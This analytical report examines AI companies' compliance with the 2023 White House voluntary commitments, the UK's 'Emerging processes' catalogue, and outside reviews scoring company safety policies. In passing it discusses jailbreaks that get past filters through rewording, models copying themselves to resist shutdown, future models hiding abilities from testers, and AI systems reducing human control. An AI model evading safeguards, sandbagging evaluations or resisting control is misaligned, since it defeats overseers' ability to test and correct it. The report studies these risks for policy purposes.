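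Public documents also reveal little about how well a company tested. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The commitment sets no minimum amount of testing, so a rushed week may satisfy it. The researchers excluded press reports, so they could not have considered this story.

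Companies were much more willing to publish good news about their models than information about risks. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they needed to do anyway to attract customers. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, such as those involving weapons or child safety, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Public reporting has the second-highest score of the eight commitments mainly because four of its seven indicators cover capabilities, limitations and permitted or forbidden uses, much of which would appear in an ordinary product manual.

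### Reporting flaws to companies

The commitment on outside reports is easier to test directly, because anyone can send a company a report and wait for a reply. In February 2024 a researcher writing in a personal capacity tested the fifteen companies that had signed by then this way, scoring Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind separately. The test covered ordinary security flaws and flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It also drew on related promises some of the companies had made in Britain.

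Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, while Scale AI scored 4 and Stability AI scored 1. The average was about 11. A company could have scored 17, enough for a place in the top five, just by listing a contact email address and answering its messages. This is a gap in adoption, since publishing an email address requires no new research. The companies had already published one for journalists, and the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes.

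Companies handled security flaws better than model flaws, and those that used a single process for both did better overall. This suggests that inexperience was part of the problem, since software companies have taken reports of security flaws for decades but have much less practice with jailbreaks.

The test results differ sharply from those of Wang and colleagues. Nvidia had a perfect score in the test but failed both of Wang and colleagues' indicators, because they found no evidence that it offered a bounty or prize. OpenAI passed both indicators but scored only 12 in the test. The ten months between the two assessments may explain some of the difference, but they also measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies offered the rewards they had promised for reporting flaws, while the test measured whether a report reached someone who would respond. Getting a response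 seems more important, since a bounty does little good if nobody reads the reports.

The researchers credited OpenAI with extending its bounty programme to problems with its models, citing the company's 2023 announcement. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer in 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. If he was right, OpenAI would lose one or both of its passes, leaving it level with Anthropic or just behind.

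Stein-Perlman thought Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment with programmes that excluded jailbreaks and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. He argued that the wording was so loose that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. A company could therefore pay for reports of a login-page bug on its website, refuse to pay for a prompt that makes its model give weapons advice, and still claim to have kept the commitment.

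### Advancing safety research

Under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research. Wang and colleagues had to decide what this meant. They passed any company that produced research or built tools for safeguards and safety evaluations, and twelve of the sixteen companies met that standard.

The companies that passed did so in very different ways. Apple, which came last overall, passed because it had published some papers. Nvidia had released a toolkit for building safer chatbots, and Scale AI had created a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI passed because of its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks. Adobe failed because the researchers did not count its work on fairness as safety research.

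All of this may be useful, but a company with one relevant paper does as well on the indicator as a company with hundreds of safety researchers. The result also doesn't depend on what the research finds. If all sixteen signatories published papers on how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, and every paper concluded that its method failed, all sixteen would pass. They would have kept their promise honestly, since failed experiments are a normal part of research and can be valuable, but nobody would be any better at detecting hidden aims.

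Doing what the text asks on email addresses and bounties directly reduces the problem, because people who find flaws can tell a company about them once it starts answering reports. But a high score for safety research, even twelve out of sixteen, shows only that companies are working on a problem, not that they are close to solving it.

### What public evidence cannot show

A failed indicator means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything, so Google might protect the weights of its Gemini models extremely well and still fail because it published nothing specific about them. The researchers also acknowledge that their search may have missed old documents that companies deleted or made hard to find on their websites.

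Some companies may also have passed indicators they should have failed. Nobody inspected the companies, so a pass depends on their own statements being true. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company undermined those steps elsewhere. Meta passed the indicator for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although its message encryption stops anyone from spotting child sexual abuse on its platforms. The researchers doubted whether such broad commitments meant much.

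It is even harder to determine whether the promises changed what companies did. The scores describe companies at one moment, with no comparison to their behavior before signing. Meta's passes for climate research and education rest on documents from 2022, and one of Salesforce's passes rests on a document from 2019. Promises made in 2023 cannot have caused these activities to start, though the activities may fit the text of the promises.

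Scoring a few companies that never signed, such as Mistral AI, on the same 30 indicators would have helped show whether the commitments changed what companies did. If those companies had scored as well as the signatories, that would suggest the commitments had little effect. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because companies that already follow a practice are more willing to promise it.

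### What the companies said

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the results gave good evidence that companies had adopted some technical measures, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, flaw reporting by outsiders and public reporting. These results largely agree with Wang and colleagues' own findings, but they rest on short replies from companies that knew a journalist would publish them.

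A White House spokesperson told the magazine that the administration was grateful for the companies' progress. But Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, thought technology companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, according to Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to Transformer that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

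Companies also tended to judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce counted a bounty programme towards its commitments without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment alongside what the company has done about it. Such a page lets critics check specific claims, though it doesn't prove that a company has done enough.

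After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A refusal to comment is weak evidence of a company's intentions, but companies could now drop the commitments without upsetting the administration that had asked for them. The scores stop at the end of 2024, and the researchers describe their work as a one-off analysis, so it cannot show whether any company later dropped them.

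### How to write better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state the goal of each future commitment and what evidence would show that a company had kept it. The researchers also recommend fitting commitments to each company's role. They cite a separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, which gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties. Finally, they recommend that governments require public progress reports, perhaps six months after signing, which could also reveal whether companies had changed their behaviour.

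These changes would help most with promises like the one on reporting flaws. Requiring a public contact address and a reply within two weeks would leave little room for dispute about whether a company had complied. The changes might also make companies less willing to sign, since a company may accept vague wording but refuse a precise demand. For safety research, a government could specify a budget or a number of staff, but companies would still be promising effort rather than results.

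## The UK catalogue of 42 safety practices, October 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The government wanted each policy to cover nine areas, and it organised its own catalogue, "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", around the same nine. Companies could use the catalogue to develop their policies, and others could use it to see what a good policy might contain.

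Outside organisations, including the Alignment Research Center, the RAND Corporation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested practices and commented on drafts. The companies also saw the document before publication. Many of the practices match those in a survey of experts that the Centre for the Governance of AI ran in spring 2023, but this is not independent confirmation that they are good ideas, since the Centre contributed to both.

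Some companies already followed some of the practices, while academics and civil society groups were still considering others. The catalogue rarely indicates which practices were already in use, so readers can't easily tell them from untried proposals.

### The nine processes

| Process | Practices | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Decide in advance which levels of risk call for safeguards or a pause |
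| 2. Model evaluations and red-teaming | 4 | Test models throughout their life and let outsiders test them too |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Tell governments, other companies and the public about models and their risks |
| 4. Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Protect models, data and premises from hackers, thieves and disloyal staff |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Receive and handle outsiders' reports of flaws |
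| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Research watermarks and other ways to recognise AI-generated content |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Study risks, build defensive tools and share the results |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Filter requests and answers, restrict suspicious users and prepare to withdraw a model |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data for dangerous, private or biased material |

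The total of 42 counts only headings, and some headings contain several requests. The one on allowing outside evaluators, for example, contains eight. The catalogue also repeats some requests, such as telling governments and other companies about risk assessments, which appears under both capability scaling and information sharing. The catalogue is much more detailed than the eight American commitments, but comparing 42 with eight overstates the difference.

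### What the British changed

Six of the processes come from the White House list. Five of them match one American commitment each, and the other, on model reporting and information sharing, combines two (sharing information with governments and companies, and publishing reports on models). The UK catalogue leaves out the last American commitment, to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. It adds capability scaling, misuse monitoring and data audits.

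The UK catalogue also extended the practices it inherited to more of a model's life cycle. The Americans had tied red-teaming to major public releases. The UK government suggested that companies start before training, by testing earlier models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. Before a training run, a company would also send the government a description of the planned model, its data and its computing power, along with an argument that the run was safe enough to begin. Officials could then raise concerns before the company had spent tens of millions of pounds. But the government acknowledged that the right public bodies to receive such information might not exist yet.

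The catalogue is also much more specific about outside testing than the White House text, which mentions only "independent domain experts". In the British version, testers should get enough time, permission to discuss their results, and access to versions of the model without safeguards. They should also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Testing only the safeguarded version would miss what someone could do after stealing the model, or downloading it if its weights are public, and removing its safeguards.

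The UK catalogue asked for less on watermarks than the US voluntary commitments of July 2023. In the US commitments, companies promised to "develop and deploy" ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. The UK suggested that they "research" and "explore" such methods, though it included text, which the US commitments had left out. The weaker wording probably describes the state of the technology more accurately, but it would also be easier to satisfy.

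The new process on misuse mostly concerns models that customers use through an API, which lets them send requests while the model stays on the company's computers. The company can then block a request for weapons advice, check the answer before sending it, or generate several answers and show only the least harmful. It can ask customers who want fewer safeguards for identification, and ban people who keep triggering the filters. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model or go back to an older one, which the government suggested rehearsing occasionally. Developers who publish their weights can do little of this, because they no longer control the copies.

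For data audits, companies would search their training data for material such as private information, child sexual abuse images and instructions for making weapons. They might bring in biosecurity experts to recognise dangerous biological information that a programmer would overlook. They would also check customers' fine-tuning data, since a small amount can change a model's behaviour considerably.

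### How responsible capability scaling works

Responsible capability scaling comes first in the catalogue and connects most of the other processes. A company decides in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous, so that it doesn't have to decide when the product is finished and investors are pressing for its release.

The idea was new. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. Companies therefore had less than two months' experience with the process when the UK put it first in its catalogue.

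To see how the seven practices fit together, suppose a company sells a model called Alder and plans to train a more capable one called Birch. The numbers below are invented because the catalogue contains none.

**Assessing the risk.** Before training Birch, the company tests Alder and some small trial versions of Birch, collects expert forecasts, and considers Birch's likely benefits. It concludes that Birch might help amateurs break into computer networks. It assesses the risk before training because even an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it. It will repeat the assessment after major changes, such as giving Birch access to the web.

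**Fixing thresholds.** One aim the government gives as an example is to avoid deploying a model that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". People could disagree about what counts as significant, so the company has to define the aim in terms of observations that people with the same information would agree on. It builds a simulated office network and recruits 100 people with no hacking experience, two of whom can break in without help. It sets the threshold at 20 people breaking in with Birch's help, and adds an early-warning threshold at 10 in case Birch improves quickly between tests. It consults officials and others who would bear the risk, and publishes both numbers.

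**Attaching safeguards.** If Birch reaches 10, the company must tighten security around its weights before training it further. If Birch reaches 20, the company must not release it without identity checks on customers and filters against hacking requests. Halfway through training, 12 people break in, so the company improves its security and informs the government. When training ends, 25 people break in, and the company adds both the checks and the filters.

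**Reassessing the remaining risk.** The company repeats the test with the safeguards switched on, and five people still get past them by rewording their requests. The government left companies to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, but suggested they might use a criterion from other industries, such as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This company had set its limit at six, so it sends the government the new results and prepares to release Birch.

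**Releasing in stages.** The company first uses Birch internally, then offers it to a few hundred customers, and later opens it to the public through an API. It can fix or withdraw the model at each stage. It decides not to publish the weights, because it could never recall them and users could remove the filters.

**Preparing to pause.** If the security work had not been ready when 12 people broke in, the company would have had to stop training until it was. A pause after release would be more disruptive, so the company warns customers in advance that it may cut off access and plans how to limit the damage to their businesses. The catalogue's heading mentions only "preparations to pause", but a company that has promised to proceed only with certain safeguards in place must stop if it lacks them.

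**Reporting and outside verification.** The company tells governments and other AI companies how it tested Birch, which experts it used and who made the decisions, and it considers publishing a summary. Its board approves the whole policy, a named executive is responsible for the release, and different people handle different parts of risk management. Outsiders check that the company followed its policy. The government mentioned independent audits as one way to do this but did not specify who would carry them out or what would happen after a bad result.

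Much of this requires only organisation. Any large company can name a responsible executive, write down a threshold and warn customers about a possible pause. A company that does none of this has an adoption gap, which a list of practices could help close.

The test itself is harder, and everything else depends on it. Suppose the testers had written poor instructions for using Birch, so only eight people broke in. That result would have crossed neither threshold, and the company would have taken none of the extra precautions. Suppose that a month after release, someone then discovered a better way to phrase requests, and 30 out of 100 amateurs could break in.

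The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, issued the same week, noted that researchers and users frequently found abilities that testing before release had missed. A model could be made more capable with better prompts, better tools, new fine-tuning data, software that helps it carry out long tasks, or by using several AI systems together. None of these methods requires much computing power, so many people could try them.

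The catalogue contains some sensible precautions against dangers that tests miss, such as lower early-warning thresholds, small initial releases and further tests after release. The UK government thought companies were unlikely to be able to define tests that detect every risk reliably enough, and suggested that they also consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations. These measures make a missed danger less likely to become a disaster. But they bring back some of the judgement that thresholds were supposed to remove, since two people can easily disagree about whether an unexpected result is worrying.

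A company could also follow all seven practices and still accept a level of risk that most people would reject. A rival of Birch's developer could follow the same process with a threshold of 60 instead of 20. The government suggested consulting outsiders about thresholds because the public bears much of the risk, but the company would make the final choice.

### A menu without obligations

In the introduction, the UK government called the catalogue a "potential menu" and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of practices. It described companies as "best placed to determine their applicability" and expected only a very small number of companies at the frontier to use all the practices. The practices are nonetheless worded as instructions to companies, such as "conduct thorough risk assessments", "give external evaluators sufficient time" and "apply content filters".

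The government had decent reasons not to require these practices. The methods were months old, and the models they were meant for did not exist yet. If the government had required a practice that turned out to be useless, companies would have wasted money and scarce expertise on it. Its warning that some measures might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable" is plausible. It may be impossible to build a watermark that survives every kind of editing. An identity check is easy to build but reduces users' privacy, and a strict filter may block a safety researcher or somebody looking for help with self-harm. The government suggested that companies sample the requests they block to find out how often they block legitimate ones.

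Because companies can choose which practices to adopt, one could adopt 39 of the 42 and omit only the thresholds, the safeguards tied to them and the preparations to pause. It could then truthfully claim to follow 93% of the British catalogue, despite having left out most of the measures for stopping a dangerous project. The government pointed out that the practices are not in order of importance, and the document sets no minimum.

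Donelan called the catalogue "the start of the conversation". In the accompanying UK government press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Adam Leon Smith of BCS, a professional body for computing, went further and said the document "sets a new bar for research and development". BCS had contributed to the catalogue, so his assessment was not independent. He also thought it was difficult to discuss how to manage the safety of systems so advanced that no one had built them yet.

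In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to a public consultation, the UK government promised to update the catalogue by the end of that year. The governing party lost the general election in July. Officials can revise a list more easily than a law, but this one appears not to have been revised. The government's page for the catalogue records no update after 27 October 2023.

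### Methods the government doubted

The catalogue contains unusually frank remarks about the weaknesses of its own suggestions, including several of the most important methods. These remarks are scattered through the document, often a few paragraphs away from the practice they concern.

The gaps in evaluation are the most serious because capability scaling depends on it. The UK government wrote that accepted methods of evaluation did not exist for many relevant properties of models. Companies often learned what a model could do only after millions of people had used it. Even when a test worked, the safeguards a company had planned might not reduce the risk enough. The government also described the market for independent audits as immature, so a company that wanted an outside check might struggle to find a qualified auditor.

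The catalogue recommended testing anyway and helping to improve the science of testing. This is reasonable because a test that finds some dangers is better than no test, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

The government wrote that people with moderate skill could easily get around some watermarks, and that no existing way of identifying AI content was both impossible to evade and sure to work on a large scale. Text was especially difficult. One method makes a model slightly favour certain words, so that a detector can spot the pattern in a long passage even though a reader wouldn't notice it. But paraphrasing the passage with another AI model may remove the pattern.

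As an alternative, a company could keep a database of everything its model produces. That would be bad for privacy, so the government suggested storing only a hash of each item, a short code computed from the content. A newspaper could then check whether a suspicious image matched a code in the database without the company having to store the image. But ordinary hashes change completely after a tiny edit, so this works best against people who don't bother to hide what they are doing. The government hoped only that several imperfect methods together would make deception harder.

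Filtering training data has a different weakness. It may become less effective as models become more capable and the need for protection grows. If a company deletes every document that explains how to make a particular poison but keeps its chemistry textbooks, a capable model may still be able to work out the method from general chemistry. The government acknowledged that removing information "does not always prevent" a system from reasoning about it or discovering it, and that filtering might fail because models were getting better at generalising. It recommended filtering as one of several layers of protection.

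Some of the tools can also be misused. A program that rates how aggressive a model's answers are can help a company block the aggressive ones, but somebody else could use the same ratings to train a more aggressive model. Companies would therefore have to decide which safety tools to keep secret, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the tools work.

The government's doubts about repairing flaws matter for the commitment on reporting them, which is the one companies could most easily improve on. A company can easily publish an email address for reports but may not know how to act on them. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by finding and rewriting the faulty lines, but it can be unclear how to fix a flaw in an AI model at all. For example, users kept finding new jailbreaks after developers patched their models against earlier ones.

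This also disrupts the usual way of handling reports of flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software often tells the company privately and publishes the details later, which pressures the company to fix the flaw in time. If the company can't fix it, publication mostly helps attackers. The government suggested that public reporting might be unjustified in such cases, and that companies might have to restrict a model's use significantly if it was dangerous enough and its flaws remained.

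Security is the main exception to this uncertainty. It has eight practices, the most of any process, and many of them are standard advice about screening staff, checking suppliers, logging activity and planning for a break-in. British security agencies had already published guidance on much of this. AI models have some security weaknesses of their own, but a company can screen the people who handle its model weights without waiting for new research.

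### Where controllability appears

Controllability, the catalogue's usual word for alignment, has three main roles, none of them as a process of its own:

- It is one of four things to evaluate, along with dangerous capabilities, harm to society and security.
- It is one of eight kinds of flaw that outsiders could report, along with jailbreaks, privacy attacks and others.
- It is one of ten research topics, along with interpretability, hallucinations, bias and others.

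The UK government also suggested that companies might share an assessment of a model's controllability when they release it.

The three entries describe controllability problems slightly differently, which affects what a company would look for. Suppose a user asks a model to write a computer virus, and it does. For evaluation, a controllability problem is behaviour that neither the user nor the developer wants. The user wanted the virus, so the model passes. For vulnerability reporting, a controllability flaw is a substantial departure from what users intend, so the virus doesn't count here either, although it may be a misuse problem. But the research entry includes failing to refuse harmful requests, so researchers studying controllability would count the same answer as a failure.

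The evaluation entry also defines a controllability problem as a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do, but its only example is a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Like the American test for self-copying, a test of this ability reveals little about a model's aims. The test is still useful, because a model that can spread by itself would be harder to shut down.

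The catalogue does include some practical methods for steering a model's behaviour. In its guidance on misuse, the government recommended fine-tuning models with feedback from people or other AI systems on which answers are appropriate. Companies were already using this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many researchers would call it an alignment technique, but the catalogue presents it as a way to prevent harmful outputs. A company that followed this advice would be doing some alignment work even without a controllability process that required it.

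Capability scaling could cover models with the wrong aims, but it might not make a separate process unnecessary. The government wanted risk assessments to include all plausible and serious risks, so a company could set a threshold for signs that a model was resisting its developers, and would then have to attach a safeguard to it. Filters and identity checks could serve as safeguards against hacking, but the obvious safeguard for a model with the wrong aims is to correct them, and nobody could promise that this would work. The company could restrict the model or pause, but it might have no way to tell when it would be safe to continue.

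A tenth process called "controllability" would therefore have been hard to fill with instructions. It might have recommended feedback training, tests for unwanted behaviour and a lot of research, all of which already appear elsewhere in the catalogue. But a separate heading would have shown readers that controllability had no established method. Someone who reads only the nine existing headings would not learn that the problem exists.

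### What the companion paper called unsolved

The companion discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI addresses the problem much more directly. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both prominent in debates about AI risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Neither the reviewers nor the government endorsed it as policy.

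In this paper the UK government called preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals "an unsolved research problem". Part of the difficulty is describing what people want, because a programmer can write exact rules for a tax calculator but not for being helpful or honest. Developers therefore train a model to score well on a measure derived from people's preferences, and the model learns only an approximation of what they meant. This training had known limitations and might not work for much more advanced systems. People also disagree about values, so even a complete technical solution would not settle whose values to use.

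Robustness was also unsolved. Researchers had published thousands of papers on it, yet models still failed frequently in situations unlike their training data, and simple tricks often got around their safeguards. The paper described safety testing as "ad-hoc", without established standards or scientific grounding.

Researchers had broadly two ways to check whether a model would behave as intended, and according to the paper, both had serious limits. They could look inside the model, but they had so far explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models much smaller than those in use. They could also give the model many inputs and watch what it did, but they couldn't try every input, and nobody knew how to generalise reliably from the ones they had tried. Mathematical proofs could guarantee only some resistance to small changes in an input.

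The contrast with the catalogue is clearest when the two are side by side.

| Problem | Assessment in the companion paper | Main suggestions in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | Unsolved | Test for them, accept reports of them and research them |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Unsolved | Strengthen filters, accept reports and research robustness |
| Safety testing | No established standards | Test at every stage and improve the methods |
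| Understanding a model's internals | Explains little, and only in toy models | Research it |
| Watermarks | Not fully reliable | Research and explore them |

The suggestions for unintended goals consist of looking for the problem and studying it, while those for a stolen password or a careless supplier would prevent harm. Research is still the right response to an unsolved problem, and accepting reports of bad behaviour gives researchers something to study.

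The same paper described two ways people could lose control of AI systems if the problem remained unsolved. They might gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or more effective, until it became difficult to take control back. Or a system might reduce human control itself, which would require both a disposition to do so and enough ability to succeed. The paper repeatedly noted that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control, and that many considered it very low. According to the paper, existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

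Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, was one of the scientists who reacted to the paper, and had been working on the problem of unintended goals. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* that his company had made "substantial progress" in getting frontier AI to follow human intentions reliably. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and the problem could still be unsolved despite that progress. But the paper gave policymakers little help in telling whether this unsolved problem was barely understood, nearly solved or somewhere in between.

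The government also recognised that companies might not use safety methods that worked. In the companion paper, it compared AI safety to climate change. A company that pollutes doesn't bear all the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to stop, and an AI company may likewise do too little to prevent harm to other people. Competition adds to the problem because a company that adopts strict safety standards alone may fall behind its rivals. The catalogue still left each company to decide which practices applied to it, although these incentives could lead companies to adopt too few.

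In its press release for the catalogue, the UK government said that safety best practices "have not yet been established" for frontier AI, so the word "emerging" in the title was accurate. The government gave this as its reason for publishing the document, which shows it did not think that safety was only a matter of getting companies to adopt known practices. But it put most of its explanation of what nobody knew how to do in a separate paper, which a company working through the catalogue might not see.

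In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the UK government wrote that its first challenge was "one of knowledge", because it did not fully understand what the most powerful AI systems could do. Its main answer was the new AI Safety Institute. The institute would not certify any system as safe, because it was unclear whether any available technique could justify doing so.

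## How companies answered the UK request and how outsiders judged the answers

Seven companies answered Michelle Donelan's request. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, the same day as the catalogue, and Inflection dated its answer 30 October. Google DeepMind (2023) understood the government to have asked about seven areas, while Microsoft counted nine. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company had sent its answers in a letter of 5 October, so it was probably not working from the final list of 42 practices.

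None of the nine areas was alignment, so a company that wanted to discuss it had to do so under another heading.

### What the companies wrote

Only Anthropic had already published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* committed the company to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for a model's level of risk. Anthropic called these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, which covers systems that might explain how to make a biological weapon, but whose explanations are either too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's results. ASL-3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or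 can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 because it considered that level too far from existing systems.

Unlike most items on the British list, a promise to pause can protect people even when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because the company stops until somebody finds out. But the company has to notice that it has reached the dangerous level, and it needs a standard for resuming. In the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, and warned that they "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today". One example was examining a model's internals to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Anthropic hoped to use its best models at each level to help develop safety measures for the next.

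OpenAI was still writing its scaling policy when it answered. Under the heading of research, OpenAI (2023) wrote that current alignment techniques "will not work for superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. These techniques, including the feedback training that the UK catalogue recommended, depend on human supervision. If a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, the people giving feedback can only reward code that looks right.

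OpenAI aimed to solve this problem within four years. Its new Superalignment team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a large amount of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems. The company planned to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023.

Meta (2023) used its answer partly to defend publishing model weights. It argued that thousands of outside contributors help it find and reduce risks more quickly, though it accepted that not every model was suitable for open release. Under the heading on monitoring misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to an earlier response that lists ways to report problems with its Llama 2 model, including an email address for violations of its terms. Meta largely depended on other people to notice and report misuse of Llama 2 copies running on users'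 own computers.

Meta's section on capability scaling has no thresholds and no conditions for a pause. It describes the company's existing teams and its support for the White House commitments. Meta said, in a sentence that appears four times in the document, that it had joined the commitments because they reflected things it had been building into its products for years.

The other companies offered less on scaling. Google DeepMind said it was still exploring an approach in which staff would assign a model to a risk category before training, based on its expected performance. An expert committee could later relax the precautions if the evidence supported it. The company warned that designing such a system involved "significant, open scientific challenges". Microsoft (2023) referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy, but the two companies already had a joint board that reviewed highly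 capable models before release.

### The Cambridge-led review

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, called the publication of these policies "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare the companies and push them to do better. By 31 October, four days after the policies appeared, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had scored six of them against the 42 practices in the catalogue, leaving out Inflection's. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, whose 15 scorers included specialists in AI alignment, regulation, forecasting and security.

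For each practice, a company received two points if its policy met the practice, one if it "maybe" did, and none if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The reviewers converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, into a percentage and a grade.

| Company | Score | Grade | Praised for | Lost points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Capability scaling | Data controls and audits |
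| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Reviewing requests to use data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Security, preventing misuse |

The percentages are shares of points, with half marks for a "maybe", although the reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 points, which could come from a "yes" on 34 practices, a "maybe" on one and no points on seven, or from a "yes" on 29, a "maybe" on 11 and no points on two. OpenAI finished about one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the difference between a "yes" and a "maybe" on one practice.

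Every practice also counted equally, so a company that met none of the seven practices on capability scaling but all of the others would have scored 83%, higher than Anthropic's score.

Like the White House scores, these scores depend on what companies wrote. Anthropic lost most of its points on data because it did not describe how it collected and audited training data in general. The reviewers thought it had read the government's request as covering only its users' data. If so, the lost points reveal very little about whether Anthropic checked its training data for dangerous material.

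No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, or that of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model or going back to an older version. None did particularly well at sharing information with governments either. These are mostly failures to adopt practices that are already feasible. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers can already switch it off, but lacks a plan for doing so quickly.

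The reviewers concluded that all the companies needed to do more of what was on the list, starting with publishing their scaling policies, and that regulation was needed to ensure they did. The missing policies came later. OpenAI published its own that December, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and promised to release only models that it scored as medium risk or lower. Google DeepMind (2024) had introduced its framework by May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025, a week before the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul, according to the post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been working on theirs before anyone scored them, so the review deserves little of the credit, but companies evidently could write such policies once they decided to.

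### A closer look at the best score

Anthropic did best on capability scaling largely because it had a policy at all. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared that policy with the detailed guidance in the UK catalogue in *Responsible Scaling* (2024). They concentrated on the recommendations they thought essential to a scaling policy.

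They praised the promise to pause and wanted other companies to copy it, but found the thresholds too vague to verify. ASL-3, for instance, began at a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about whether a model had caused one.

Anthropic had tentatively suggested setting its ASL-4 threshold at the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. For accidents that deadly, regulators in other industries have set the maximum acceptable chance at between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year. On these figures, a model would reach Anthropic's threshold only when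 its risk was at least 100 times what the most permissive of those regulators would accept. The comparison is a little harsh, because crossing the threshold would trigger stricter safeguards, but until then the company could use weaker ones.

The policy also mentioned consulting governments only in the case of an extreme emergency, when Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions to help counter a reckless developer. The researchers wanted Anthropic to commit to alerting governments at a much lower level of risk and to have outsiders verify its test results sooner.

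Anthropic could have made those changes without any new science. Better thresholds would help less, because they depend on tests that can miss what a model can do. The researchers cited a finding that a language model performed better when the user offered it a $300,000 tip. They also worried that future models might have incentives to hide their abilities from testers. At ASL-4, Anthropic intended to make a positive case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures, but the researchers thought a foolproof case might be "close to impossible" to produce with existing methods. There was therefore a large gap in knowledge about the practice on which the highest-scoring company did best.

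### The practice that every company met

All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought this might mean the government had worded it too broadly or vaguely, and suggested tightening it in future versions of the catalogue.

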